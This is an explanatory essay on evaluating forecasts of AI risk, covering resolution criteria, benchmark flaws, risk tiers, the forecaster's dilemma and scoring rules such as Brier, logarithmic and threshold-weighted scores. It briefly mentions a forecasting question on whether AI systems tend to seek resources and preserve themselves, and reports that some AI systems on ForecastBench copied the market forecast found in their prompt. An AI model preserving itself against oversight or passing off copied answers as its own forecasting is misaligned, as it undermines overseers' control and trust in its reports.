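These rules are fairly precise, but the exam is much narrower than the title. A system could pass it and still be unable to run a project for a month or do most office jobs. Reading 96% as the chance that machines will match people at work would badly mislead someone deciding whether to retrain. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a much broader definition of AGI and gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Different people answered the two questions, but the definitions probably account for much of the gap.

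Even a benchmark that starts out relevant can become uninformative before a question resolves. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the benchmark. It examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

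Bad tests lower scores, while leaked solutions raise them. A question about the top score would still resolve without dispute, but nobody could say how much of that score reflected programming ability. Faulty tests may be part of the reason the best score at the end of 2025 fell short of the AI Digest survey's median forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. For longer forecasts, they favour tests whose questions are regularly renewed or never seen by developers.

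Real-world effects are closer to what people care about, but it can be hard to show that AI caused them. One of the questions in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and a second, at least ten times as large, had to follow within three years. The organisers had to explain what "cause" meant. A terrorist's use of AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would count, but AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could have happened without them. For a disaster to count, more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, would have to agree that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

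A rule like this also favours one kind of error. If 70% of the panel blamed AI for a disaster, the question would resolve "no", and forecasters who had warned of it would appear to have raised a false alarm. A party that mainly fears missed events might prefer a simple majority. The evaluator can serve parties with either preference by publishing the panel's vote along with the official outcome.

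Of the possible outcomes, declared risk tiers are the most closely tied to decisions about safeguards, because declaring a tier triggers the safeguards. They are also the outcome that an interested party can control most.

### What the criteria must fix in advance

Good resolution criteria leave as little as possible to argue about once the outcome is known. For a test of AI capability, they should specify whether unreleased models count, what tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets and which version of the test applies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems and that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on them. A higher score after that date may therefore reflect the new scaffold rather than better models.

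The criteria should name the tester and a substitute. The METR question originally named ARC Evals, as METR was then called, "or a project with similar objectives". It let METR or its substitute decide what counted as effective replication, and it provided for a panel if several testers disagreed. One skeptic still objected that a "yes" would not mean much if a model only barely met the criteria.

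Forecasters may not know what they are predicting if a question doesn't name who will judge the outcome. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. Yet a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this did not change the median estimate in either group. One participant called their forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who would judge the papers.

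Any question about change needs a baseline. For a question about explosive economic growth, the organisers required world output to be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year since 1960. A 15% rise within one year would not be enough, because recovery from a deep recession could produce it. For a question about a risk tier, the baseline should be the text of the developer's framework on a stated date, so that later edits can't change the question.

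Finally, the criteria should cover what happens if a company drops a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Cancelling the question is simple, but if companies tend to drop the categories in which they expect awkward results, the remaining questions will make AI look safer than it is. Resolving it "no" is worse, since it rewards forecasters who gave a low probability even if the danger was growing. An independent panel could instead apply the old definition to the new models, if it had enough access to test them.

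### When the developer declares the outcome

A developer that defines a risk tier, tests its own model and announces the result controls every step in resolving a forecast about that tier. It could delay a declaration by testing late or interpreting the definition narrowly. It could also declare a tier out of caution, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

A forecast that a company will declare a tier combines two predictions, one about the model and one about how the company weighs its errors. That works for someone who wants to know when the safeguards will apply, but a regulator that wants to know how dangerous models are could mistake a company's caution for evidence that its model is dangerous. The regulator would do better to ask separately whether the developer will declare the tier and whether a named outside body will find the capability. Sarma and colleagues want governments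 and philanthropists to fund more testing outside the leading companies, and mention METR and the UK's AI Security Institute among the bodies already doing some. But outside testers depend on access to the model, so their answer may come months after the developer's.

Judges who are independent of the developer also need the trust of both sides. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether the alignment problem would have a theoretical solution by 2030, as judged by experts the concerned group chose. A "yes" would have cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and left the skeptical group's unchanged. For a question about US regulation, the organisers planned to settle any ambiguity with a panel of experienced forecasters, half recommended by each camp. A panel like this would suit most disputed questions about AI.

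### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, by looking for those who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that this practice rewards forecasters for always predicting disaster. They cite economists who became famous for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis, and six Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A higher court later acquitted the scientists.

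The earlier example of forecasters A and B, in which two of twenty dangerous capabilities appeared, shows how this happens if we add a third forecaster, C, who says 90% every time.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the two events that happened | Brier score on all twenty questions |
|---|---|---|
| A (always 5%) | 0.90 | 0.093 |
| B (40% or 5%) | 0.36 | 0.101 |
| C (always 90%) | 0.01 | 0.730 |

Over all twenty questions C is by far the worst forecaster, although anyone who looks only at the two events will consider C brilliant. C is no use even to the agency that considers a missed event ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the agency followed C, it would act all twenty times and have 18 false alarms, the same result as always acting without a forecaster.

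Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 cases. An ideal forecaster, who knew everything predictable about a quantity, had an average error of 0.64. An "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts had an average error of 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35. The effect disappears when events are highly predictable, but few people would describe AI disasters that way.

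Counting disasters more heavily than other outcomes causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by $w$ whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ then gets the best expected score by reporting

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

If errors count ten times as much when a disaster happens, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 53%. An evaluator who adds this weight to reflect users' fear of missed events therefore teaches forecasters to exaggerate. Some weighted scoring rules emphasise extreme outcomes without this side effect.

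The remedy is to fix the set of questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them, including those on which nothing happened. Publishing the list in advance lets outsiders check that no question was dropped. It also guards against the opposite mistake of collecting famous alarms that came to nothing and concluding that the people who dismissed them were good forecasters. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping cases by the forecast is safe, so an evaluator can still take every event that someone gave more than a 50% chance and count how many happened.

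### The dispute over ForecastBench's questions

A fixed set of questions can still be the wrong set. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters on two types of question, which count equally towards the overall score. "Dataset questions" concern regular data series such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. "Market questions" come from four public forecasting platforms.

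Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that much of this is far from what decision-makers ask. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's success, but its objections are specific. Dataset questions come with plenty of historical data, which suits AI systems. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, whereas many clients want probabilities for a range of outcomes. The benchmark also doesn't test how well AI systems frame questions, which they did poorly in the company's own trials.

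The choice of questions affected how AI systems compared with superforecasters. In April 2026 superforecasters had a clear lead on market questions, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On another leaderboard, which used only dataset questions, one AI model scored above the superforecasters' median. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that even the market questions included some that a sports database or a climate record could settle, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

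Market questions have another weakness. ForecastBench's own team reported that some AI systems copied the market's forecast when it was in their prompt. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. A good score on such questions doesn't show that a system could forecast a new danger for which no market exists.

ForecastBench's dataset questions do have the advantage that they are easy to produce in the large numbers needed to separate skill from luck, and they need no panel to resolve them. The questions a regulator worries about are fewer, and they are slower and harder to settle. Good Judgment would like a new competition in which public and private decision-makers nominate the questions and forecasters update their answers on an open dashboard. Outsiders could also use it to test the company's claim that AI systems have not equalled superforecasters in its work for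 clients, a claim the company says rests on a small sample.

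## Choosing a scoring rule that fits the error costs

All proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but two proper rules can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. As Waghmare and Ziegel note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), this can happen even with unlimited data if the forecasters are imperfect. The rankings can differ because each rule gives more weight to the errors that matter to some users than to those that matter to others, so an evaluator who picks a rule also decides which users' needs to prioritize.

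### The loss at a single threshold

Consider a party with a decision threshold of $c$. If we scale its error costs to add up to 1, a false alarm costs it $c$ and a missed event costs it $1-c$. For the regulator in the invented case, whose threshold is 10%, the costs are 0.1 and 0.9. The threshold loss of a forecast $p$ is what the party pays for acting on it:

$$
S_c(p,y)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } p>c \text{ and } y=0 \text{ (false alarm)}\\ 1-c & \text{if } p\le c \text{ and } y=1 \text{ (missed event)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
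$$

*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a storm forecast for a fishing town. A fisherman stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%, while a restaurant owner cuts staff only if it is above 75%. If the forecast is 50%, the fisherman stays ashore and the restaurant owner hires a full staff. The fisherman then has a loss of 0.25 only if no storm comes, and the restaurant owner has the same loss only if one does.

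Threshold loss is a proper scoring rule, but a coarse one. The regulator would prepare whether the forecast was 11% or 95%, so its loss is the same for both. An evaluator can make the rule less coarse by averaging the loss over a narrow band of thresholds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) does this to score statistical models that predict which tasks an AI system will complete. It averages threshold loss over 45–55% and over 75–85%, and also uses the Brier and logarithmic scores. For most of the paper's 26 AI systems, there was too little data to show which statistical model predicted better.

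### The weights inside the standard scores

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that, technical exceptions aside, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of threshold losses:

$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 S_c(p,y)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

Here $w(c) \ge 0$ is the weight on parties with threshold $c$. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves similar results for forecasts of quantities.

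To find the weights in a familiar score, we can ask which parties a forecast of $p$ would lead into error. If the event happens, every party with a threshold of $p$ or more has failed to act, and each loses $1-c$. If the event does not happen, every party with a threshold below $p$ has acted for nothing, and each loses $c$. So

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

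Setting $w(c)=2$ everywhere gives $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. Setting $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$ gives $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is the logarithmic score.

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Parties that consider a missed event more than nine times as bad as a false alarm have thresholds below 10%, and only a tenth of the score's weight is on those thresholds. The logarithmic score puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 1% as on one of 50%, and its weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%.

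Both scores implicitly weight error costs, and their weights are symmetric around 50%. A party that considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm therefore counts exactly as much as one that considers the reverse true. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why that should suit public forecasts in general. The theorem also rules out a proper score without weights, so an evaluator cannot avoid the problem by switching to one.

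Simple accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, suits only parties that consider the two errors equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used an AI model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combined forecasts of 30% and 80% using several formulas and got results from 55% to 86%. Accuracy can't distinguish these results because all are above 50%, but a party with a threshold of 70% would act on some and not others.

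### How much the choice matters

A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". In their comparison of solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin but an infinite logarithmic score. Selten's objection is weaker when the event is a catastrophe, since a forecast of 0% gives even the most cautious party no reason to prepare.

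Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. Their rankings by Brier score and by logarithmic score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15. The person who ranked third by Brier score ranked last by logarithmic score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong.

Ten people are a small sample, but Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast of the crowd. By Brier score, the crowd beat 519 of them. Under a rule that emphasised low thresholds, it beat only 333, just over half. The crowd was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this came with poor forecasts of the changes that did occur. A regulator that mainly fears missing a new danger may therefore gain less from averaging many forecasts than Brier scores suggest.

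### Why multiplying the penalty fails

Multiplying the Brier score by $w > 1$ whenever the event happens rewards forecasters for overstating its probability. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ has an expected score of $wq(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = wq/(wq+1-q)$. With $w=9$, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%.

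The exaggeration also counts the user's concern about missed events twice. A regulator that considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm already allows for this by acting at 10%. If forecasters exaggerate as the rule encourages, they will report more than 10% once they believe the chance is above about 1.2%. The regulator would then act as if a missed event were 81 times as bad as a false alarm. Forecasting software can also learn to exaggerate. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) warns that weighting a score by the outcome encourages forecasts that depart from the true distribution.

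### Weighting the thresholds instead

The sound method is to choose $w(c)$, the weight on each threshold $c$. Any choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report gets the best expected score, if no range of thresholds has zero weight.

Suppose a regulator knows only that its threshold is somewhere between 2% and 10%. The evaluator can spread the weight evenly over that band and put none elsewhere. Flores and colleagues developed such scores in response to medical statisticians who objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. To calculate the score, replace any forecast below 2% with 2% and any forecast above 10% with 10%, and call the result $\tilde p$. The average threshold loss over the band is then

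$$\frac{(1-\tilde p)^2-0.81}{0.16}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \frac{\tilde p^2-0.0004}{0.16}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Elliott and colleagues describe a less drastic option, which gives each threshold $c$ a weight of $1/c$. The score is $p-1-\ln p$ if the event happens and $p$ if it does not. Every party loses the same amount from a false alarm, but the loss from a missed event depends on the party's threshold. A party with a threshold of 10% loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a missed event.

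The table shows how forecasters A and B from the earlier example score under these rules. A always forecast 5%, B forecast either 40% or 5%, and two of the twenty events happened.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.101 | A |
| Logarithmic score | 0.346 | 0.322 | B |
| Weight of 1/c | 0.250 | 0.217 | B |
| Equal weight from 2% to 10% | 0.070 | 0.031 | B |
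| Threshold loss at 9% (the agency) | 0.091 | 0.036 | B |
| Threshold loss at one third (the company) | 0.067 | 0.133 | A |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the rules use different scales. B has the best score under every rule that emphasises low thresholds, and even under the logarithmic score.

With the narrow band, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% loses nothing by reporting 11%. That report is harmless to this regulator but misleads anyone with a higher threshold. Adding a small share of the Brier score solves the problem, since the mixture is strictly proper.

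Merkle and Steyvers recommend a flexible family of weights, proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. The evaluator first sets the central threshold, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, from the error costs, then chooses the sum $\alpha+\beta$ based on how sure the party is of that threshold. A larger sum concentrates the weight more closely around the threshold. The sum made little difference to their rankings when the central threshold was between 20% and 80%. It mattered more at extreme thresholds, which many parties worried about AI risks would have. For a threshold of 2%, an evaluator should try several sums and report whether the ranking changes.

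### Asymmetric rules and rules for one decision-maker

Some asymmetric rules are instead meant to measure skill fairly when events are rare. A calibrated forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of about 0.02, while one who says 50% has 0.25. The first looks far better, but may only have had easier questions. Robert Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) introduced a family of proper rules that correct for this. Under standard rules, a calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score when forecasting 50%. Winkler's rules can assign the worst expected score to a different forecast, such as the event's usual frequency, so that merely repeating that frequency earns no credit. He tested one of them on rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

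How often an event usually happens doesn't show how bad each kind of error is for the user. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a proper rule that amounts to threshold loss with the threshold set at the event's usual frequency. For an event that happens 1% of the time, this rule treats a missed event as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how the user weighs the two errors.

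A scoring rule for a single decision-maker can be based on the decision they face. *Tailored Scoring Rules for Probabilities* (2011), by Johnstone, Jose and Winkler, develops rules that align the forecaster's interests with the decision-maker's. In the simplest version, the forecaster's penalty is the loss the decision-maker incurs after choosing the best action given the forecast. Raeth and Ludwig explain that any loss function with finite limits yields a proper rule in this way.

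Suppose the regulator can prepare fully at a cost of 1, or pay 0.2 for a safeguard that halves a possible loss of 10. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10q$, the safeguard $0.2+5q$ and full preparation 1. The third action adds a second threshold, so the regulator should do nothing up to 4%, buy the safeguard between 4% and 16%, and prepare fully above 16%. Its tailored score is five times the threshold loss at 4% plus five times the threshold loss at 16%, apart from an amount that is the same for every forecaster.

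Merkle and Steyvers point out that fitting a scoring rule to the error costs requires decision-makers to state what each outcome is worth to them, which may be impossible when many people use one forecast. A company planning its own safeguards could do this, and separate groups within the public might, but the public as a whole could not.

### Grading forecasts of dates

When the forecast is of a date, the error costs determine which percentile to use. Suppose each year of preparing too late is nine times as bad for a party as each year of preparing too early. Making its target date a year later avoids one unit of loss if the event is still to come by then, but adds nine units if the event has already happened. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance that the event comes before the target date is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The party should therefore be ready by the forecast's 10th-percentile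 date, before which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening.

The matching score is the quantile loss. For a 10th-percentile date $x$ and an event at time $t$, it is

$$0.1\,(t-x)\ \text{ if } t\ge x,\qquad 0.9\,(x-t)\ \text{ if } t<x.$$

Suppose a forecast has a 10th percentile of 2028 and a median of 2036. If the capability arrives in 2031, a party that was ready in 2028 has a loss of 0.3, and one that relied on the median has a loss of 4.5. If it arrives in 2045, the losses are 1.7 and 0.9, so the early date is worse by only 0.8.

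AI forecasters usually publicise their medians, which suit only users who consider a forecast that is a year too late exactly as bad as one that is a year too early. Users who need the 10th percentile can't infer it from the median. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated forecasts of when a product would fail. In one case, a poorly informed forecaster had a median of 5.67 months and a 10th percentile of 3.15 months, while a better-informed forecaster had a median of 4.48 months and a 10th percentile of 3.90 months. The forecaster with the later median gave more reason to prepare early, because greater uncertainty widens a forecast in both directions.

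Many forecast AI milestones have not happened yet. Taggart, Loveday and Louis show that an evaluator can still grade percentiles by treating every date after the evaluation as the date of the evaluation. For example, if a capability has not arrived when forecasts are graded at the end of 2030, a forecast that put the 10th percentile at the end of 2028 has a loss of 0.2, and one that put it in 2035 has no loss. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, but these interim scores favor those who named late dates, so they mean little until some of the events have happened. There is no equivalent method for mean dates, because a mean depends on how far off the latest possible dates are, which nobody can check in 2030.

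### Grading forecasts of benchmark scores

For a benchmark, the danger is usually a higher result than expected, so a cautious party should prepare for a high percentile of the forecast. Planners in other fields already grade forecasts at a high percentile. For example, *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses the quantile loss at the 95th percentile for planners who need enough capacity. At that level, the loss penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size.

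If forecasters give a full range of probabilities, an evaluator can grade all of it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the stated probability that the result will be $z$ or lower. Then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual result $y$ was $z$ or lower and 0 if it was not. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the result be at most $z$?" As *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains, the CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged evenly over all percentiles. It therefore gives a party that prepares for the 95th percentile no more weight than one that prepares for the 5th.

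The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the term inside the integral by a weight for each $z$, so errors can count more over the range of results that matters. Suppose a regulator would change its plans only if the best score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench passed 75%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. A forecaster who had been certain of 62% would have a CRPS of 20 points, and one who had been certain of 70% would have 12. If only results above 75% count, both have 7 points, since both forecasts would have led the regulator to the same mistake.

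These weights determine which results count, but they don't penalize underestimates more than overestimates. To do that, the evaluator has to weight the percentiles, as the asylum forecasters did.

Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows why weighting is better than grading only the cases in which some forecast was extreme. If either of two competitors can add a case to the comparison by forecasting heavy rain, one of them can do so whenever they expect the other's forecast to score worse. A weighted score prevents this by including every case.

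Scoring AI forecasters on one yes-or-no question instead of a full range of outcomes can reverse their ranking. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable language models had better Brier scores when each forecast was reduced to a yes-or-no question about a single cut-off. They did worse over long horizons under CRPS, which scores the full range. They made large errors about unusually high outcomes, which the single cut-off didn't reveal.

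*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts with half the correct spread to forecasts with twice the correct spread, and finds that the CRPS favours the narrower, overconfident forecast, while the logarithmic score usually favours the wider one. Among leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths, one ranked sixth by logarithmic score and second by CRPS. A party that fears surprises has reason to check both scores.

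### Grading forecasts of risk tiers

Risk tiers resemble the levels of a weather warning, for which meteorologists have designed scores. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, ask the designers of a warning service to set the boundaries between levels, a weight for each boundary and a single decision threshold $c$. The penalty for being on the wrong side of a boundary is the boundary's weight multiplied by $1-c$ for a missed event or by $c$ for a false alarm. The best strategy is to forecast the highest level that has a probability above $c$ of being reached or exceeded.

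Suppose a developer's framework has a High tier and a Critical tier above it. A regulator with a threshold of 10% gives the High boundary a weight of 1 and the Critical boundary a weight of 4. The penalties are then:

| Forecast | Outcome below High | Outcome High | Outcome Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| High | 0.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Critical | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the next model will reach High or above, and a 3% chance that it will reach Critical, the right forecast is High because its expected penalty is 0.19, compared with 0.24 for "below High" and 0.47 for Critical.

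The weights should usually rise with the tier. Higher tiers come up less often, so with equal weights a forecaster who is poor at predicting them could still have a good average score. When the costs are hard to estimate, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths suggest making each weight inversely proportional to how often the tier occurs. AI has too short a record for that, so the weights would have to come from judgements about harm.

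They advise against giving each level of a public warning its own threshold, and the same problem arises with risk tiers. Suppose a regulator weights two tiers equally but sets a threshold of 10% for High and 2% for Critical, and the forecast is 9% for High or above and 3% for Critical. Forecasting "below High" and forecasting Critical have the same expected penalty, and forecasting High is worse than either. The regulator would struggle to explain why its best options were doing nothing and declaring the top tier. If error costs differ that much between tiers, a separate forecast for each tier is clearer.

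Questions should also cover a tier "or above", rather than each tier alone. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) considers a service that issues a warning when any one of three severity levels has a probability of at least 10%. A forecast of 9% for each level triggers no warning, while a forecast of 11% for the mildest level and 0% for the others does. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of danger at the mildest level or above, so it would also trigger a warning if the levels were cumulative.

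Targets for detection and false alarms are a poor substitute for these scores. Each year, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aimed to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire weather and to keep false alarms to no more than 40% of its warnings. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths point out that, late in the year, a forecaster who had comfortably met the first target but was failing the second would do best to warn only when almost certain. An AI regulator with similar targets could give its forecasters a reason not to warn of a real danger.

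### Whether to keep a standard score

Standard scores make it easier to compare forecasters. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so many forecasters already have a record under one or the other. A standard score also avoids a dispute over weights, which each party would like to set in its own favour. A tailored score that covers only a few thresholds ignores much of the information in their forecasts, so the evaluator may need more questions to separate skill from luck.

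But an evaluator who uses the Brier score still accepts a set of weights, which can hide differences that matter to a cautious party. Taggart's method of splitting a score into parts can reveal these differences. Thresholds below 10% contribute 0.012 to forecaster A's Brier score and 0.005 to B's, so B is much better for parties with low thresholds. The remaining thresholds contribute 0.081 for A and 0.096 for B, so A scores better overall.

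The evaluator can use both a standard score and tailored ones, because forecasters get their best expected score under every proper rule by reporting honest probabilities. It can announce a standard score to the forecasters and later calculate each party's tailored score from the same forecasts, using weights the party set in advance. For its own decisions, a party should rely more on its tailored score, provided the gap between forecasters is too large to be due to chance.

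The announced score still affects where forecasters put their effort. The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 1% when the true chance is 3% no more, on average, than a forecast of 52% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 16 times as much as the second. A party with a threshold of 2% needs forecasters to distinguish 1% from 3%, so the logarithmic score is better to announce for unlikely dangers. The evaluator can set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, so that a single answer can't produce an infinite score.

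## Comparing forecasters for users with different thresholds

Once the parties have stated their thresholds, an evaluator can calculate how much each party would have lost by following each forecaster. For example, suppose two new forecasters, again called A and B, answer the same 100 questions about AI risks, and five of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Questions | Events that happened |
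|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90 | 2 |
| A | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| B | 1% | 60 | 0 |
| B | 12% | 40 | 5 |

The ten questions to which A gave 30% are all among the forty to which B gave 12%. A's warnings were rarer and more often right, but A thought two of the five events that happened were very unlikely. B warned of all five, but gave the same 12% to 35 events that did not happen. On the standard scores, A has the better Brier score (0.0407 against 0.0438) and B has the better logarithmic score (0.157 against 0.162).

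### What each party would have lost

A party with a threshold $c$ between 1% and 12% acts on ten questions if it follows A, and has seven false alarms and two missed events. If it follows B, it acts on forty questions and has 35 false alarms and no missed events. Over the hundred questions, its total threshold loss is

$$7c + 2(1-c) = 2 + 5c \ \text{ with A}, \qquad 35c \ \text{ with B}.$$

A party with a threshold between 12% and 30% still loses $2+5c$ with A. With B it never acts, so it misses all five events and loses $5(1-c)$.

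The table applies these formulas to the three parties from the invented case. The last column is for a party that has no forecaster and knows only that about 5% of such events happen. That party should always act if its threshold is below 5%, and never act otherwise.

| Party | Decision threshold | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with no forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed public | 2% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
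| Regulator | 10% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Developer | 25% | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The public should prefer B, and the regulator and the developer should prefer A. The public would do better to act on every question than to follow A. B is no use to the developer because it never gives a probability high enough for the developer to act on.

A and B are equally good at a threshold of about 6.7%, where $2 + 5c = 35c$. Switching from A to B avoids two missed events but adds 28 false alarms, so B is better for anyone who considers a missed event more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

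### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A Murphy diagram extends this comparison to every threshold by plotting each forecaster's average threshold loss against thresholds from 0 to 1. Ehm and colleagues named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who described similar graphs in 1977. The curves for A and B coincide below 1%, where a party would act on every question whichever forecaster it followed. B's curve is lower from 1% to 6.7%, and A's is lower from 6.7% to 30%. Above 30% the curves coincide again, because the party would never act whichever forecaster it followed.

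The area under a forecaster's curve is half their Brier score. (Dimitriadis and colleagues double the threshold loss, so in their version the area is the whole score.) A has the better Brier score partly because the band of thresholds where A is better is about four times as wide as the band where B is better. The width of a band does not depend on how many people have thresholds inside it, or on how much they stand to lose.

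If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster dominates, and users don't need to agree on a threshold. The dominant forecaster also does at least as well under every proper scoring rule, since each rule is a weighted sum of threshold losses. To check for dominance, an evaluator needs to compare the curves only at the probabilities the forecasters gave and just below them, because the curves are straight lines in between. Forecaster B has the lower loss at a threshold of 1%, and forecaster A has the lower loss just below 12%, so neither dominates.

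In the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues studied, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated the Korean Space Weather Agency, so a user could choose between the two without deciding how to weigh errors. But dominance is rare among forecasters of similar skill. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for the ten forecasters in Merkle and Steyvers's comparison, which uses artificial data that imitate a real survey of the public. Only three of the 45 possible pairs had a dominant member. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but a different one was best between 2% and 4%, where the threshold of a user worried about catastrophes might well fall.

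### Economic value and net benefit

A threshold loss of 2.5 means little by itself. Meteorologists make such figures easier to interpret by calculating a forecast's relative economic value, which is the share of the avoidable loss that it removes:

$$V = \frac{\text{loss with no forecaster} - \text{loss with the forecaster}}{\text{loss with no forecaster}}.$$

A perfect forecaster has a value of 100%, one that is only as good as knowing the usual frequency has a value of 0%, and one that is worse than that has a negative value.

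| Party | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed public | −11% | 63% |
| Regulator | 44% | 22% |
| Developer | 13% | 0% |

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues distinguish this value from a forecast's quality, which is its overall agreement with what happened. They point out that a large gain in one can bring little gain in the other. If B had given 0% instead of 1% to the sixty questions on which nothing happened, B's Brier and logarithmic scores would have been slightly better, but none of the three parties would have acted differently.

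Medical researchers use a related measure, called net benefit, to decide whether a test or risk score is worth using. For $n$ patients and a threshold $c$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}.$$

For the regulator, $c/(1-c)$ is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct warning. Following A gives it a net benefit of $3 - 7/9$, or about 2.2 per hundred questions, equivalent to 2.2 correct warnings and no false alarms. Following B gives it about 1.1. Doctors usually see results like these plotted as a curve over a range of thresholds, alongside curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

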